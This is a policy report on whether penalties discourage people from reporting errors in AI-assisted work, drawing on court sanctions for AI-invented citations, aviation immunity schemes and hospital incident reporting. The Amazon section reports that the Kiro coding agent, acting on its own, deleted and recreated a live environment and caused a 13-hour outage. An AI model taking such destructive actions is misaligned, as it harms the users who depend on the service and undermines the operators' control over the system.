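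Courts do sometimes punish lawyers for waiting to disclose errors. In 2023 a Colorado lawyer named Crabill discovered his errors before a hearing, did not alert the court and falsely blamed an intern. He was suspended for a year and a day and had to serve 90 days of it, according to Vaquill. But a court can punish a lawyer for waiting only if it can show that the lawyer knew about the errors. The judges in *Fletcher* had no reason to doubt that Hersh first learned of her errors from them, and a lawyer who had known for weeks could easily claim the same.

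The Ninth Circuit now also requires lawyers to explain where an error came from. In another of Sethi's cases, he filed a notice that called two invented citations "errors" and supplied real ones. The judges held that this wasn't enough, because he should have told the court that the original cases did not exist and that AI had produced them. The requirement makes corrections far more useful to anyone counting AI failures. But some lawyers who would have quietly fixed a citation may now correct nothing, because they don't want to announce that a chatbot invented it.

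None of these cases shows that fear of punishment caused the lying. Hersh and Rounds misled judges in a system that punishes errors, but there is no comparison group of similar lawyers who faced no penalty. They might have done so because they were embarrassed or worried about what their clients would think.

### Errors that never reach a judge

Charlotin's list leaves out two important groups: lawyers who corrected an error before a judge wrote an order about it, and lawyers whose errors nobody found. Charlotin warns that he does not track all fake citations. A lawyer who catches an invented case the night before filing leaves no public record, and neither does one who withdraws a faulty brief after a phone call from the other side.

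These omissions could make candour look safer than it is. Suppose that 200 lawyers discover fake citations in their own filed briefs. Half report them, and ten of those lawyers face serious consequences. The other half stay silent, and courts catch ten of them, six of whom face serious consequences. Among the cases courts know about, the rate of serious consequences is 10% for lawyers who reported and 60% for those who stayed silent, so reporting looks six times safer. But when the lawyers who were never caught are included, only six of the 100 who stayed silent faced serious consequences, compared with ten of the 100 who reported. A review of court decisions like Feldman's therefore can't establish whether staying silent is risky, although it can show that lying to a judge is.

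The opposite bias is also possible. If judges often accept a quick correction without writing an order, the written decisions leave out the cases that went best for candid lawyers and make candour look riskier than it is.

In *LNU*, the government's lawyers responded to Sethi's brief without mentioning the fake cases. Once the judges became suspicious, they checked briefs he had filed in two other appeals and found five more citations to cases that did not exist. This was one careless firm, and a search of briefs by ordinary lawyers would probably find far fewer. Still, the case suggests that the chance of detection can be low even when any reader could expose the error by looking up a citation.

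The share of errors that courts catch must be even lower for subtler mistakes. The Ninth Circuit judges distinguish fabrications, such as an invented case, from inaccuracies, where the case is real but doesn't support the argument. They think inaccuracies may be more dangerous in the long run, because a reader has to study the case to notice them and may attribute them to poor reasoning. They cite 2024 tests in which two AI tools made for lawyers gave false or unsupported answers to 17% and 33% of questions. Newer tools may do better, but if their remaining errors are mostly inaccuracies, courts will catch a smaller share of them. Statisticians can sometimes estimate how many cases are missing from a list, but only with assumptions about how cases come to light.

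### Harsher penalties or better counts

Judges and lawyers disagree about how severe the penalties should be. In April 2025, a New York judge said they usually ranged from $1,500 to $5,000. By December, an Oregon court had fined a lawyer $15,500 for citing fake cases and not being candid or apologetic enough about it. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Bloomberg Government that it might take a "ruinous" fine to get lawyers' attention.

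Some arithmetic supports her. Suppose that checking a brief lowers the chance of a fake citation by five percentage points, and that courts catch one fake in five. With a $3,000 fine, checking saves the lawyer $30 on average, which would pay for six minutes of work at $300 an hour. With a $50,000 fine, it saves $500, which would pay for an hour and 40 minutes. If lawyers facing the smaller fine check their citations properly, it must be mostly because they care about their clients, reputations and licences.

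But other judges have been more lenient. Elrod quotes an earlier Fifth Circuit decision that a reprimand may be enough for a lawyer who meant no harm, had no previous offences and had already apologised. In the Seventh Circuit, a dissenting judge complained of an "astonishing number" of false citations in a brief, and the UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* criticises the majority for tolerating them. As in the economic model, a bigger fine would also give lawyers more reason to hide a known error, unless courts reserved it for those who did not come forward.

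Heavy fines probably cause less information to be hidden in court than they would in policing or medicine. Opponents and judges have the brief and can look up every case it cites, so they can find invented citations even if the lawyer doesn't admit to them. But they depend more on the lawyer's honesty to learn how the error happened and which tool produced it.

In Bloomberg Government's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* (2026), Oliver Roberts, a law professor and practising lawyer, points out that nobody knows whether larger fines deter lawyers, or whether orders to disclose AI use make any difference. To get better data, he proposes that Congress require the office that administers the federal courts to publish figures on AI-related sanctions and fee awards, much as it already does for sanctions against lawyers in bankruptcy cases.

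His proposal would replace one researcher's count with an official one. But the official count would cover only sanctions in federal courts, leaving out state courts, quiet corrections and undetected errors. The count would be much more useful for studying concealment if judges also recorded whether the lawyer who signed the brief, an opponent or the court found each error. If fines rose and the share of errors that lawyers reported themselves then fell, that would be evidence that punishment discourages reporting.

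### "User error" at Amazon

Employers rarely publish anything like a court opinion when AI-assisted work goes wrong. The best-known workplace case, Amazon's, became public mainly because employees talked to the Financial Times.

In December 2025, a tool that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending stopped working in one region. Four people familiar with the matter told a newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes by itself. According to The Decoder's summary of the newspaper's report, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which caused a 13-hour interruption. Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon also called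 the AI's involvement a "coincidence".

Both accounts could be true. Somebody gave the agent too much access, and the agent then used it destructively. A person with the same access might have done something less drastic.

A second dispute followed in March 2026, after Amazon's shopping site had four serious failures in a week. An internal document for a meeting about them listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back months, but someone removed the phrase before the meeting. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) recounts that the Financial Times had seen both versions. Amazon responded that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still described the cause as "unrelated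 to AI" and as a user error that its systems had allowed to spread.

The engineer probably should have checked the advice. But when an AI tool gives false information, a person acts on it and a website breaks, that would usually be called an AI incident. Amazon attributes none of its failures in these months to AI, but it accepts that an AI tool was involved in two of them. The Financial Times also reported an outage involving another of Amazon's AI tools, which would make at least three, though Amazon says no second event affected its cloud business.

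Outsiders can classify an incident differently from the company involved. The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) classes the December outage as an AI incident and notes that Amazon blamed user error. But the OECD's monitor could list the outage only because people had leaked the details.

Amazon blamed the user but still made changes, whereas blaming pilots once kept investigators from looking at the B-17's levers. After the December outage, Amazon required a second person to review access to live systems, and in March it updated its internal guidance. These changes may well prevent similar failures, but Amazon's customers, who can also use Kiro, can't tell from them how often the agent does something destructive.

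The Next Web's *Bosses want you to use AI. Then they credit the AI* claims that Amazon laid off staff for an AI agent's mistakes. Amazon publicly attributed the failures to its engineers, but its statements do not mention disciplining anyone, and there is no good evidence that it punished them. Roytburg describes layoffs of about 14,000 people in October 2025 and 16,000 in January 2026, but links them to efficiency and company culture, and the October round came before the December outage.

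In this case, the engineers' colleagues revealed the AI's role and Amazon played it down, so it doesn't show workers hiding AI errors because they fear punishment. Amazon sells AI coding tools and has pushed its own staff to use them, which gives it a commercial reason to prefer user error as the explanation. An employer with that incentive might record AI failures as human mistakes even if its workers were completely open.

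Amazon's reported response to the March failures could still give engineers a reason to hide AI use. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reported a new approval requirement, but Amazon denies introducing one. If a company did require extra approval only for AI-assisted changes, the rule would slightly penalize AI use. An engineer in a hurry could avoid the delay by not mentioning the AI.

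### Engineers who stopped using AI at Adidas

Thomas Prommer, an engineering executive at Adidas, said his engineers stopped using AI when they had to credit it, because they didn't want their best work "footnoted as 'cowritten by Claude'". Crediting the outcome instead of the tool worked better, according to The Next Web, which drew on reporting by Business Insider.

These engineers were worried about losing credit for good work, which is a social penalty for using AI, though none of them had been punished for a mistake. Their fears may be reasonable. Deepak, an IT developer in India, told Business Insider that he began openly crediting his coding agents, and that his managers soon assumed the AI had done all his good work. He thinks this held up a promotion. He was still responsible for checking what the AI wrote, so he could also be blamed for its errors.

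Prommer's account is also only one manager's recollection, and it includes no figures for AI use before or after the rule. Some coding assistants add a line naming themselves as co-author, so a manager would notice if those lines disappeared. But code pasted from a chatbot in a browser would have no such line. Prommer would therefore have had trouble telling whether engineers had stopped using AI or started hiding it.

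## Aviation: reports before and after changes in punishment

Since 1956, American aviation officials have offered people who report their own mistakes protection from punishment, withdrawn it and offered it again. This lets us compare reporting before and after the changes, which nobody can yet do for AI. The changes weren't experiments, though, and other things often changed at the same time.

The early American schemes dealt with near midair collisions, in which two aircraft pass dangerously close. A pilot who reports one may be admitting to breaking a rule. The table shows how the protection from punishment changed. The FAA regulates American aviation, and NASA researches aviation as well as spaceflight.

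| From | Who received reports | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | Civil Aeronautics Board | Names kept secret, and reports not used against anyone |
| July 1959 | FAA | None, and investigations could lead to punishment |
| January 1968 | FAA | No punishment for anyone involved in a reported near miss |
| January 1972 | FAA | No immunity |
| May 1975 | FAA | No punishment for anyone involved, with exceptions, and for many kinds of safety problem |
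| April 1976 | NASA | The same, and NASA removes the names |
| July 1979 | NASA | No fine or suspension for the reporter, with exceptions that include recent offenders |

### Immunity for near misses, 1968 to 1971

The 1956 scheme still let officials punish a pilot if they learned of a violation some other way. By 1959 the Civil Aeronautics Board thought new reports contained only what it already knew. According to the FAA's *Voluntary Pilot Report of Near Mid-Air ("Near-Miss") Collision* (1959), the government ended the scheme and relied on the FAA's own investigations.

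The FAA later came to believe that fear of enforcement was keeping pilots from reporting near misses. Its *Near Midair Collision Study* (1968) promised no action against anyone involved in a near miss reported that year, even if they had broken the rules. The FAA then extended the promise because it wanted to measure the effect of its new safety measures, as it explained in *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969). Immunity ended on 31 December 1971. According to the FAA's official chronology, quoted in Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2007), the agency saw no need to continue because later reports had confirmed the findings from 1968.

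Accounts of how pilots responded conflict. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980), a law-journal article, says that reports fell dramatically after the FAA withdrew immunity, until there were too few to be useful. This is weak evidence that punishment suppresses reporting, because the article gives no yearly counts and says that immunity lasted about a year when it lasted four. It also relies on testimony to Congress from 1979, when aviation groups were fighting to keep immunity in a later scheme.

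Finlayson and Ims (1983), in *Nuclear-Power-Safety Reporting System*, a study for the American nuclear regulator, say that pilots filed few reports even while immunity was in force, because they didn't trust the promise. If so, the number of reports can't have fallen by much when immunity ended.

Even a large fall in reports could have another explanation. FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1972) cancelled the special postage-free form on the day that immunity ended. Pilots then had to report by radio or telephone, or contact an FAA office, and some may have stopped reporting because it was more trouble. Without yearly counts from before, during and after the immunity, we can't tell from this episode how much punishment affects reporting.

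A large collection of reports can give a misleading picture of danger. Most of the hazardous near misses reported in 1968 happened in busy airspace near large airports with air traffic control, but most of that year's 38 collisions happened in quieter airspace, at or near airports without it.

### From the regulator to NASA

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountainside in Virginia, and 92 people died. The crew had misinterpreted an ambiguous procedure. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly crashed the same way on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots and told the FAA, but there was no accepted way to pass the warning to other airlines.

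The FAA responded with a much broader reporting programme in May 1975. Under its *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), the FAA would not discipline anyone involved in a violation if one of them reported it within five days. This promise did not cover accidents, crimes, recklessness, gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Pilots and controllers remained wary of reporting to the agency that could punish them. The Air Line Pilots Association, a union, wanted a third party to process the reports and keep them confidential.

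The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to collect the reports instead, and NASA began accepting them on 15 April 1976. The immunity was almost the same as before, so this change is close to a test of whether it matters who receives the reports.

The change seems to have greatly increased reporting. Eisenbraun writes that the number of reports rose about tenfold. Billings, Lauber and colleagues counted 1,464 reports in the scheme's first three months (*NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System*, 1976). About 99% of the reporters gave their names, although the scheme was voluntary. By 1979 NASA was receiving more than 5,000 reports a year, compared with the 2,000 that the scheme's designers had expected.

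The tenfold figure also comes from the 1979 testimony, so it has the same weakness as the earlier fall. Most aviation organisations had opposed the FAA's programme but encouraged their members to use NASA's. Before agreeing to do so, they had persuaded the government to keep airline names and aircraft makes and models out of the database. Some of the increase may therefore be due to these endorsements and concessions, though the organisations might not have supported the programme if the FAA had kept the reports.

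In the economic model, someone who doubts a promise of immunity is less willing to report, because they might be punished anyway. Moving the reports to NASA reduced that risk without changing any fine.

### How the NASA system protects a reporter

A report goes through several steps:

1. The reporter sends NASA a form, with their name and contact details on a strip that tears off.
2. A lawyer with aviation experience checks it for accidents and crimes. NASA sends reports of accidents to the accident investigators and reports of crimes to the Justice Department, with the reporter's name attached. It does not search the reports for violations of FAA rules.
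3. An analyst with experience in the relevant kind of flying or air traffic control reads it and may telephone the reporter for details.
4. NASA stamps the date on the strip and posts it back to the reporter. Staff also delete the names of people and companies, and any aircraft numbers, from the report.
5. If the FAA discovers the violation some other way, the reporter can use the strip to prove that they filed a report.

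The proof prevents a fine or a suspended licence only if the violation was inadvertent, the reporter filed within ten days of it, and the FAA had not found the reporter in violation of its rules during the previous five years. The violation also must not have involved a crime or an accident, or shown that the reporter was unqualified or incompetent. Even when the proof prevents a penalty, the FAA can still record the violation, which may make the reporter ineligible for this protection next time.

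William Reynard, who directed the system, distinguishes two kinds of protection. "Use immunity" prevents the FAA from using a report, or information derived from it, against anyone. "Transactional immunity" protects people from punishment for the reported event even if the FAA has evidence from elsewhere. In *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, he argues that a reporting scheme might succeed without transactional immunity but not without use immunity.

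The system is a form of blame-free reporting, with some of the exceptions of a just culture. In the first three months, NASA applied the exception for accidents to 12 reports, which it forwarded with the reporters' names attached. Outside these exceptions, Finlayson and Ims found no known breach of confidentiality in more than 32,000 reports.

### The fight over immunity in 1979

In March 1979 Langhorne Bond, the head of the FAA, proposed to end transactional immunity. He argued that NASA already protected people who filed reports by removing their names, so immunity only helped those whom someone else had caught. He complained that one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation.

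According to Bond's figures, the FAA completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, and immunity prevented another 116, or about a quarter of the total. Congressman John Burton replied that the FAA could have avoided losing some of these cases. In about 28% of the blocked cases, it had failed to ask NASA within the 45-day limit whether anyone had filed a report.

NASA's managers also examined roughly 3,300 FAA requests asking whether a report existed about a particular incident. They found one in only 175 cases, or about 5%. The system's defenders took this as evidence that immunity did little damage to enforcement. It also means that very few people involved in these incidents had filed a report, even though doing so might have spared them a penalty.

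This contradicts the economic model, which predicts that people will report whenever reporting is free and silence could cost them a fine. Those who didn't report may not have realised they had broken a rule, may have missed the deadline, or may not have known about the system. NASA's advisory committee found that awareness was poor among people other than professional pilots and controllers. Removing a penalty will not produce reports from people who don't know they made an error or don't know where to report it.

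After protests from aviation groups and Congress, Bond accepted a compromise. From July 1979, immunity covered only the person who filed the report, not everyone involved, and excluded anyone the FAA had already found in violation. Critics had expected reports to fall sharply if immunity ended, and Eisenbraun thought even the compromise might discourage people with earlier violations from reporting.

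Reporting doesn't seem to have collapsed. NASA had received just over 17,000 reports by the time of the change and more than 32,000 by about the start of 1983. That is roughly 5,300 a year before the change and 4,300 after. The narrower immunity may have caused some of the fall, but so may the government's firing of three-quarters of its air traffic controllers after a strike in 1981. Controllers had written almost 45% of the earlier reports.

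Reporting later grew substantially under the narrower immunity. The system was receiving 32,000 reports a year by 1997, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997), and NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* puts the total since 1976 at more than two million. More flying and greater awareness probably explain part of this growth, but it did not require protecting everyone involved.

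### Denmark and the Netherlands

In 1997 Denmark opened air traffic controllers' incident reports to the public, and in 1998 controllers filed half as many reports as in 1996. If the policy caused the drop, the deterrent was probably publicity, which is much like the social penalty for admitting to AI use.

A 2001 Danish law made reporting mandatory, confidential and non-punitive. Naviair, which runs the country's air traffic control, reportedly received more than 900 reports in the first year, up from about 15 the year before. Because the law introduced a duty to report at the same time as it removed punishment, the increase can't be attributed to removing punishment alone, though it often is. Many of the new reports probably described minor events that controllers would not have thought worth reporting before.

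The figures for aircraft that came closer together than the rules allow are more informative. Reports of these events are said to have risen from about 15 to between 40 and 50, which is about a threefold increase rather than a sixtyfold one. If the true number of events stayed the same, controllers had previously left about two-thirds of them unreported, which is a serious gap. We can't tell from these figures how much of the increase came from confidentiality, immunity or the new duty.

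Punishment became more likely in the Netherlands. In December 1998 an airliner at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport abandoned its take-off because a jumbo jet under tow was crossing the runway. Nobody was hurt, but prosecutors charged three air traffic controllers, and the number of incident reports filed by controllers reportedly fell by half afterwards.

This case is closer than the Danish one to punishing users for AI errors, because prosecution penalizes the error itself. But it is weak evidence. The claim lacks yearly counts and an independent measure of how many incidents occurred, so we can't rule out that controllers had fewer incidents to report. Still, it would be surprising if greater care alone had halved reports in a single year.

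### Reports that the regulator left out

An incident that pilots report openly can still be missing from the official figures. After the 1981 strike, the FAA often cited falling numbers of near midair collisions as evidence that flying was at least as safe as before. The Aviation Consumer Action Project, an advocacy group, was sceptical and used a freedom-of-information request to get the original reports from three of the FAA's nine regions.

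In *Aviation Safety*, a report for Congress, Moore (1987) writes that the group found the FAA had left a significant number of near misses out of its database. The agency later acknowledged that near misses had been rising steadily since the strike, and it revised two years of figures.

| Year | First count | Revised count | Share missing from the first count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 286 | 475 | 40% |
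| 1984 | 299 | 589 | 49% |

The first counts missed much of the total and most of the increase from 1983 to 1984, which was 24% in the revised counts but less than 5% in the first.

Moore attributes the error to how the FAA handled reports. Staff entered a report in the database only after an inspector had investigated it. Inspectors never investigated some reports, and others never reached headquarters. In 1985 the FAA began requiring its offices to forward every report promptly and log it on arrival.

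The FAA wanted to show that the system was safe without the fired controllers, and it cited the low numbers publicly until outsiders checked them. None of this proves that anyone deliberately hid near misses, but the FAA had a reason to accept the more comfortable account, as Amazon did when it attributed its outages to user error. More immunity for pilots would not have helped, because they had already reported these near misses.

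Giving the reports to a third party doesn't remove this problem entirely. On New Year's Eve 2007, Don Brown complained on the Get the Flick blog that NASA and the FAA were about to release a safety report they had tried to suppress. But he considered NASA's reporting system the most effective safety programme of his career.

### Did more reports prevent accidents?

Some reports clearly exposed dangers that were then removed. One pilot flying at night near Las Vegas descended to 3,500 feet, the altitude a controller had assigned, and then learned that the minimum safe altitude there was 4,800 feet. His was the second such report. NASA alerted the FAA, which changed the local procedures.

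Billings and colleagues report that in the first three months of its aviation reporting program, NASA sent out 130 warnings about possible hazards and received 108 replies. In 51 cases, the people responsible had acted or intended to act. In another 19, they were already working on the problem when the warning arrived.

Bond was less impressed, and told Congress that the FAA's regional directors unanimously thought the system had provided no significant information the agency didn't already have. NASA's advisory committee strongly supported the system but admitted in 1979 that it had not yet significantly changed how American aviation was organised. Neither side was neutral, since Bond wanted to limit immunity and a business-aviation lobbyist chaired the committee.

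None of this shows that accidents fell because reports increased. To show that, researchers would need to separate the effect of the reports from the effects of better aircraft, equipment and training, and check whether immunity made pilots less careful, which could happen under the economic model. Bond reported that enforcement actions against airlines and their staff had fallen by 22% even though traffic had grown, but that figure doesn't measure how often people broke the rules.

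Near-miss counts can't be used to answer the question either. Reports of near midair collisions rose every year from 1982 to 1985, yet 1985 had 24 actual midair collisions, the second-lowest total in 20 years. *Number of Pilot-Reported Near Midair Collisions (NMAC) by Degree of Hazard* shows that pilots' reports to the FAA then fell from 758 in 1985 to 102 in 2011. Flying may have become safer, or pilots may have reported a smaller share of incidents. In *Near Mid-Air Collisions* (1989), GAO, Congress's auditor, warned that much of the data is subjective and that nobody knows about the incidents pilots don't report.

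The TWA crash also shows that a report helps only if it reaches the right people, because the FAA already knew about the United crew's narrow escape.

### Pilots and AI users

Finlayson and Ims thought that the NASA system could work in other industries. They recommended that nuclear plants adopt its main features, which are voluntary reports, anonymity, limited immunity and an independent organisation to run the scheme. Nuclear operators, like pilots, could help to explain errors that official reports described too briefly. People who use AI could do the same, but AI lacks several of the conditions that help reporting in aviation.

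A pilot who reports a confusing approach may avoid a crash on a later flight. This may explain why, according to Eisenbraun, only about 3% of the reports to NASA concerned matters that the FAA might punish. Most people seem to have been warning about hazards rather than seeking immunity. Users who sign AI-assisted work have less reason to do that, since a lawyer who reports that a chatbot invented a case mostly helps other lawyers. A reporting scheme for these users might therefore have to offer other rewards or make reporting very easy.

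Controllers can also see many errors on radar, and aircraft carry equipment that warns pilots of a possible collision. The Flight Safety Foundation describes an American rule that requires reports of some of these warnings. A pilot therefore knows that an incident may come to light even if they don't report it. If nobody keeps an AI tool's drafts, the officer who finds the phantom colleague may reasonably expect that nobody else will. A law like California's, which requires police to keep the first draft, makes AI use more like aviation because others could still discover the error.

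Aviation authorities also count flights, so they can tell whether near misses are rising faster than traffic. Similar counts of AI uses are rare.

The FAA could promise immunity because it controlled the penalties it was waiving. A police chief can't do the same for an officer who reports an AI error, because some of the penalties come from prosecutors, courts and colleagues. Removing names from reports would therefore be especially valuable, because it can protect officers from people who haven't promised them immunity.

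Reports are harder to anonymize when the mistake is in a signed document. NASA can describe a near miss without identifying the flight. If a reporting scheme for AI errors published the title of an invented court case, anyone could search for the brief that cited it and find the lawyer's name. The scheme would have to leave out such details, even though they might help developers find the fault.

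NASA's exceptions would also exclude many of the most serious AI errors. In aviation, an event that destroys an aircraft or injures someone is an accident, and NASA passes the report on with the reporter's name. An AI error that sent an innocent person to jail would be comparable to an accident. The officer's report might also suggest perjury, which NASA's rules would treat as a possible crime. The Heber City draft that said an officer had turned into a frog would fit the system much better, because the mistake was obvious and did no harm. An AI reporting scheme that copied NASA's rules would therefore probably collect more information about near misses than about incidents.

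## Hospitals and laboratories: fear of blame and the limits of protection

Hospitals resemble AI-assisted offices more than cockpits do, because medical errors are often hard to see. A patient who gets the wrong drug may seem to be getting sicker from the original illness, much as a false sentence in a police report looks like all the others. If the error is discovered, the doctor or nurse responsible may face a lawsuit or disciplinary action.

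A hospital records an error only if somebody recognises it as something to report and is willing to report it. If staff recognise 40% of errors and report half of those, the hospital records 20%. Protection from punishment might persuade staff to report every error they recognise, but the hospital would still miss 60%.

### Why better-led units recorded more errors

In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) found that hospital units with better leadership and teamwork had more drug errors on record, though she had expected fewer.

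Edmondson's paper opens with a heart-surgery patient who was receiving lidocaine, an anaesthetic, instead of heparin, which prevents blood clots. An evening nurse found the wrong bag more than a day after the patient's admission. At least six health professionals had been responsible for the patient between the prescription and the discovery. In her view, failing to notice an error is as critical as making one.

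She studied eight randomly chosen units in two teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators read patients' charts and visited the units every day, and collected confidential written reports. They counted preventable drug errors that harmed patients or could have. The rate varied about tenfold between units, from 2.3 to 23.7 per 1,000 patient days (a patient day is one patient spending one day in hospital).

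Of the units' 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists, 159 also answered a survey. Units whose staff rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly had higher error rates, with a rank correlation of 0.74 (1 would mean identical rankings). Higher staff ratings of the unit's performance and working relationships correlated about as strongly with higher error rates. A second researcher, who had seen neither the survey answers nor the error counts, spent time in each of the eight units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the ranking by error rate, except for one unit. The manager of the most open unit thought a "nonpunitive environment" was essential. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said that her manager made her feel "on trial".

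Edmondson concluded that staff in the open units were more willing to report errors. The pattern was no weaker after allowing for the severity of patients' illnesses, which might have been greater in better-led units. Harm from drugs that involved no human error was unrelated to leadership. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors that investigators knew about from voluntary reports, compared with 0.31 for errors that they also found in the charts.

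With only eight units, though, the gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could easily be due to chance. Units that scored lower in the survey on holding mistakes against people had more recorded errors, but that correlation (0.44) was not statistically significant. Voluntary reports depend on noticing errors as well as admitting them. The better-led units also intercepted more errors, so their staff may have been more alert as well as less afraid.

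Edmondson acknowledges that she could not tell how many errors each unit really made, so recorded rates are a poor way to compare units. Suppose a unit where staff report openly makes 20 errors per 1,000 patient days and records 90% of them, while a unit where staff fear blame makes 30 and records 20%. The open unit's recorded rate is 18 and the fearful unit's is 6, so the fearful unit appears to make a third as many errors when it actually makes 50% more. A police chief who compared precincts by their recorded AI errors could make the same mistake, and disciplining the precinct with the highest rate would teach the others not to report errors.

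Government regulators in England used incident reports to assess the safety of hospitals (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015, *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*).

### How much harm hospitals record

The Office of Inspector General (OIG), which audits the US health department (HHS), avoids Edmondson's problem by identifying harm to patients independently and then asking their hospitals whether they recorded it. HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* covered people on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans, who left hospital in October 2008. The hospitals' incident reporting systems had captured only 14% of the harmful events. Staff did not think another 61% needed reporting, and the remaining 25% were of kinds they usually reported but had not this time.

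The newest study, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025), covered patients discharged in October 2018. Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025) reports that 154 hospitals answered questions in 2023 about 266 harm events. The hospitals had captured 94 of the events (35%) and missed 49%, and it was unclear whether they had captured the other 16%.

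Hospitals may have become better at looking for harm to patients without their staff becoming more likely to report it. TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* treats the fall in missed harm, from 86% to 49%, as an improvement. But the study that found 86% counted only harm captured by incident reporting systems, while the study that found 49% also counted harm captured by other surveillance. In the later study, reviews of medical records flagged 54% of the captured events, and real-time monitoring of patients flagged 40%.

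The table shows why hospitals missed events in the newer study, according to TechTarget. (Advisory Board gives 18% instead of 16% for events that hospitals did not normally record.)

| Reason the hospital gave | Share of missed events | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Staff did not consider the event to be harm | 46% | Recognition |
| Staff could not distinguish it from the patient's illness | 20% | Recognition |
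| Recording it was not standard practice | 16% | The hospital's own rules |
| The hospital's systems should have captured it | 8% | Unclear, and could include fear |
| It happened after the patient left | 4% | Lack of opportunity |

If these answers are accurate, staff missed about two-thirds of the events because they didn't recognize them as something to report, and promising not to punish anyone would have done little to change that. Some were not errors at all, since staff regarded them as known complications or side effects. Fear could explain more of the missed events in the older study, where 29% were of a kind that staff usually reported. But a busy nurse might also have forgotten to fill in the form.

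The hospitals' answers probably understate the role of fear. They were answering a federal inspector about five years after the events, and few would volunteer that their staff were afraid to report. Fear can also affect what people recognise as harm. A hospital worried about lawsuits has a reason to define harm narrowly, and a nurse who dreads an investigation may persuade herself that a complication was unavoidable.

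Hospitals often did not act on the events they recorded. Of 48 captured events with enough information, hospitals investigated 17, and only 11 of those investigations led to improvements. Government rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events to outside authorities, but HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that they had reported only five. Hospitals' willingness to report matters here, because their staff had already recorded the harm. HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* found that doubts about confidentiality also made some hospitals reluctant to share safety data with a national programme, although Congress had passed a law in 2005 to encourage such sharing. Arlen has a similar worry that employers will avoid creating evidence against themselves.

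### Rewarding reports and compensating patients

The University of Illinois Medical Center at Chicago combined protection for people who report incidents with financial pressure on departments that don't. *Responding to patient safety incidents* (McDonald, Helmchen and colleagues, 2010) describes the hospital's just culture policy, which began in 2004. The hospital accepts anonymous reports, and its newsletter praises people who report promptly. It also makes clinical departments pay more towards malpractice insurance if they fail to report harm to a patient.

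The number of reports doubled after the hospital took these steps. One of them, the insurance charge, penalises concealment, although the department pays instead of the individual. The hospital introduced both measures together, and the economic model predicts that either would increase reporting, so the doubling is not clear evidence for blame-free reporting, though people often cite such results in its favour. Lambert, Centomani, Smith and colleagues, in *The "Seven Pillars" Response to Patient Safety Incidents*, found that the increase in reports and a fall in malpractice claims lasted more than seven years. They studied only this health system, so other changes there could have contributed.

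Of the 2,353 reports that the hospital received in 2007–08, nurses wrote 61% and doctors 4%. Hospitals usually employ more nurses than doctors, nurses spend more time with patients, and a quarter of the reports were anonymous or came from other people. Still, the doctors' low share is worrying for anyone planning an AI reporting scheme, because doctors, more than nurses, resemble the lawyers and police officers who sign the work.

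Doctors are sometimes willing to report errors, and a convenient system seems to encourage them. *Voluntary Medical Incident Reporting Tool to Improve Physician Reporting of Medical Errors* (Okafor, Doshi and colleagues, 2015) describes a web form designed for emergency departments. Reports rose from 81 in 2009, the form's first year, to 561 in 2012, or from 0.07% to 0.44% of visits. Senior doctors on the teaching staff wrote 60% of the 2012 reports. Some growth is normal, though, as people hear about a new tool.

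However, a new reporting system may not remove old fears. *Incident reporting systems*, a comparison of two hospital divisions, reports that some longer-serving nurses in the internal medicine division still associated reporting with blame after a new system replaced paper forms. If an employer has already disciplined people for AI errors, staff may remember this long after it promises to stop.

Hospitals also worry that admitting errors will bring more lawsuits. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) tested this at the University of Michigan. From 2001, the university's hospitals told patients when an investigation found an error, and offered them compensation. If the hospitals found no error, they explained why and fought the claim.

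| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per 100,000 patient visits and stays, monthly | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per 100,000 patient visits and stays, monthly | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |

Total liability costs fell by about 59% as a share of revenue. Kachalia and colleagues caution that malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan in the later years. Even so, disclosure seems unlikely to have greatly increased the hospitals' costs.

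Kachalia and colleagues counted claims, not staff reports, so their study does not show whether staff became more candid. Michigan's doctors also had protection that most users who sign AI-assisted work lack. The hospitals generally settled claims in their own name, so few doctors appeared in the national database of malpractice payments. A lawyer who signs a brief containing cases invented by AI has no comparable institution to take the blame.

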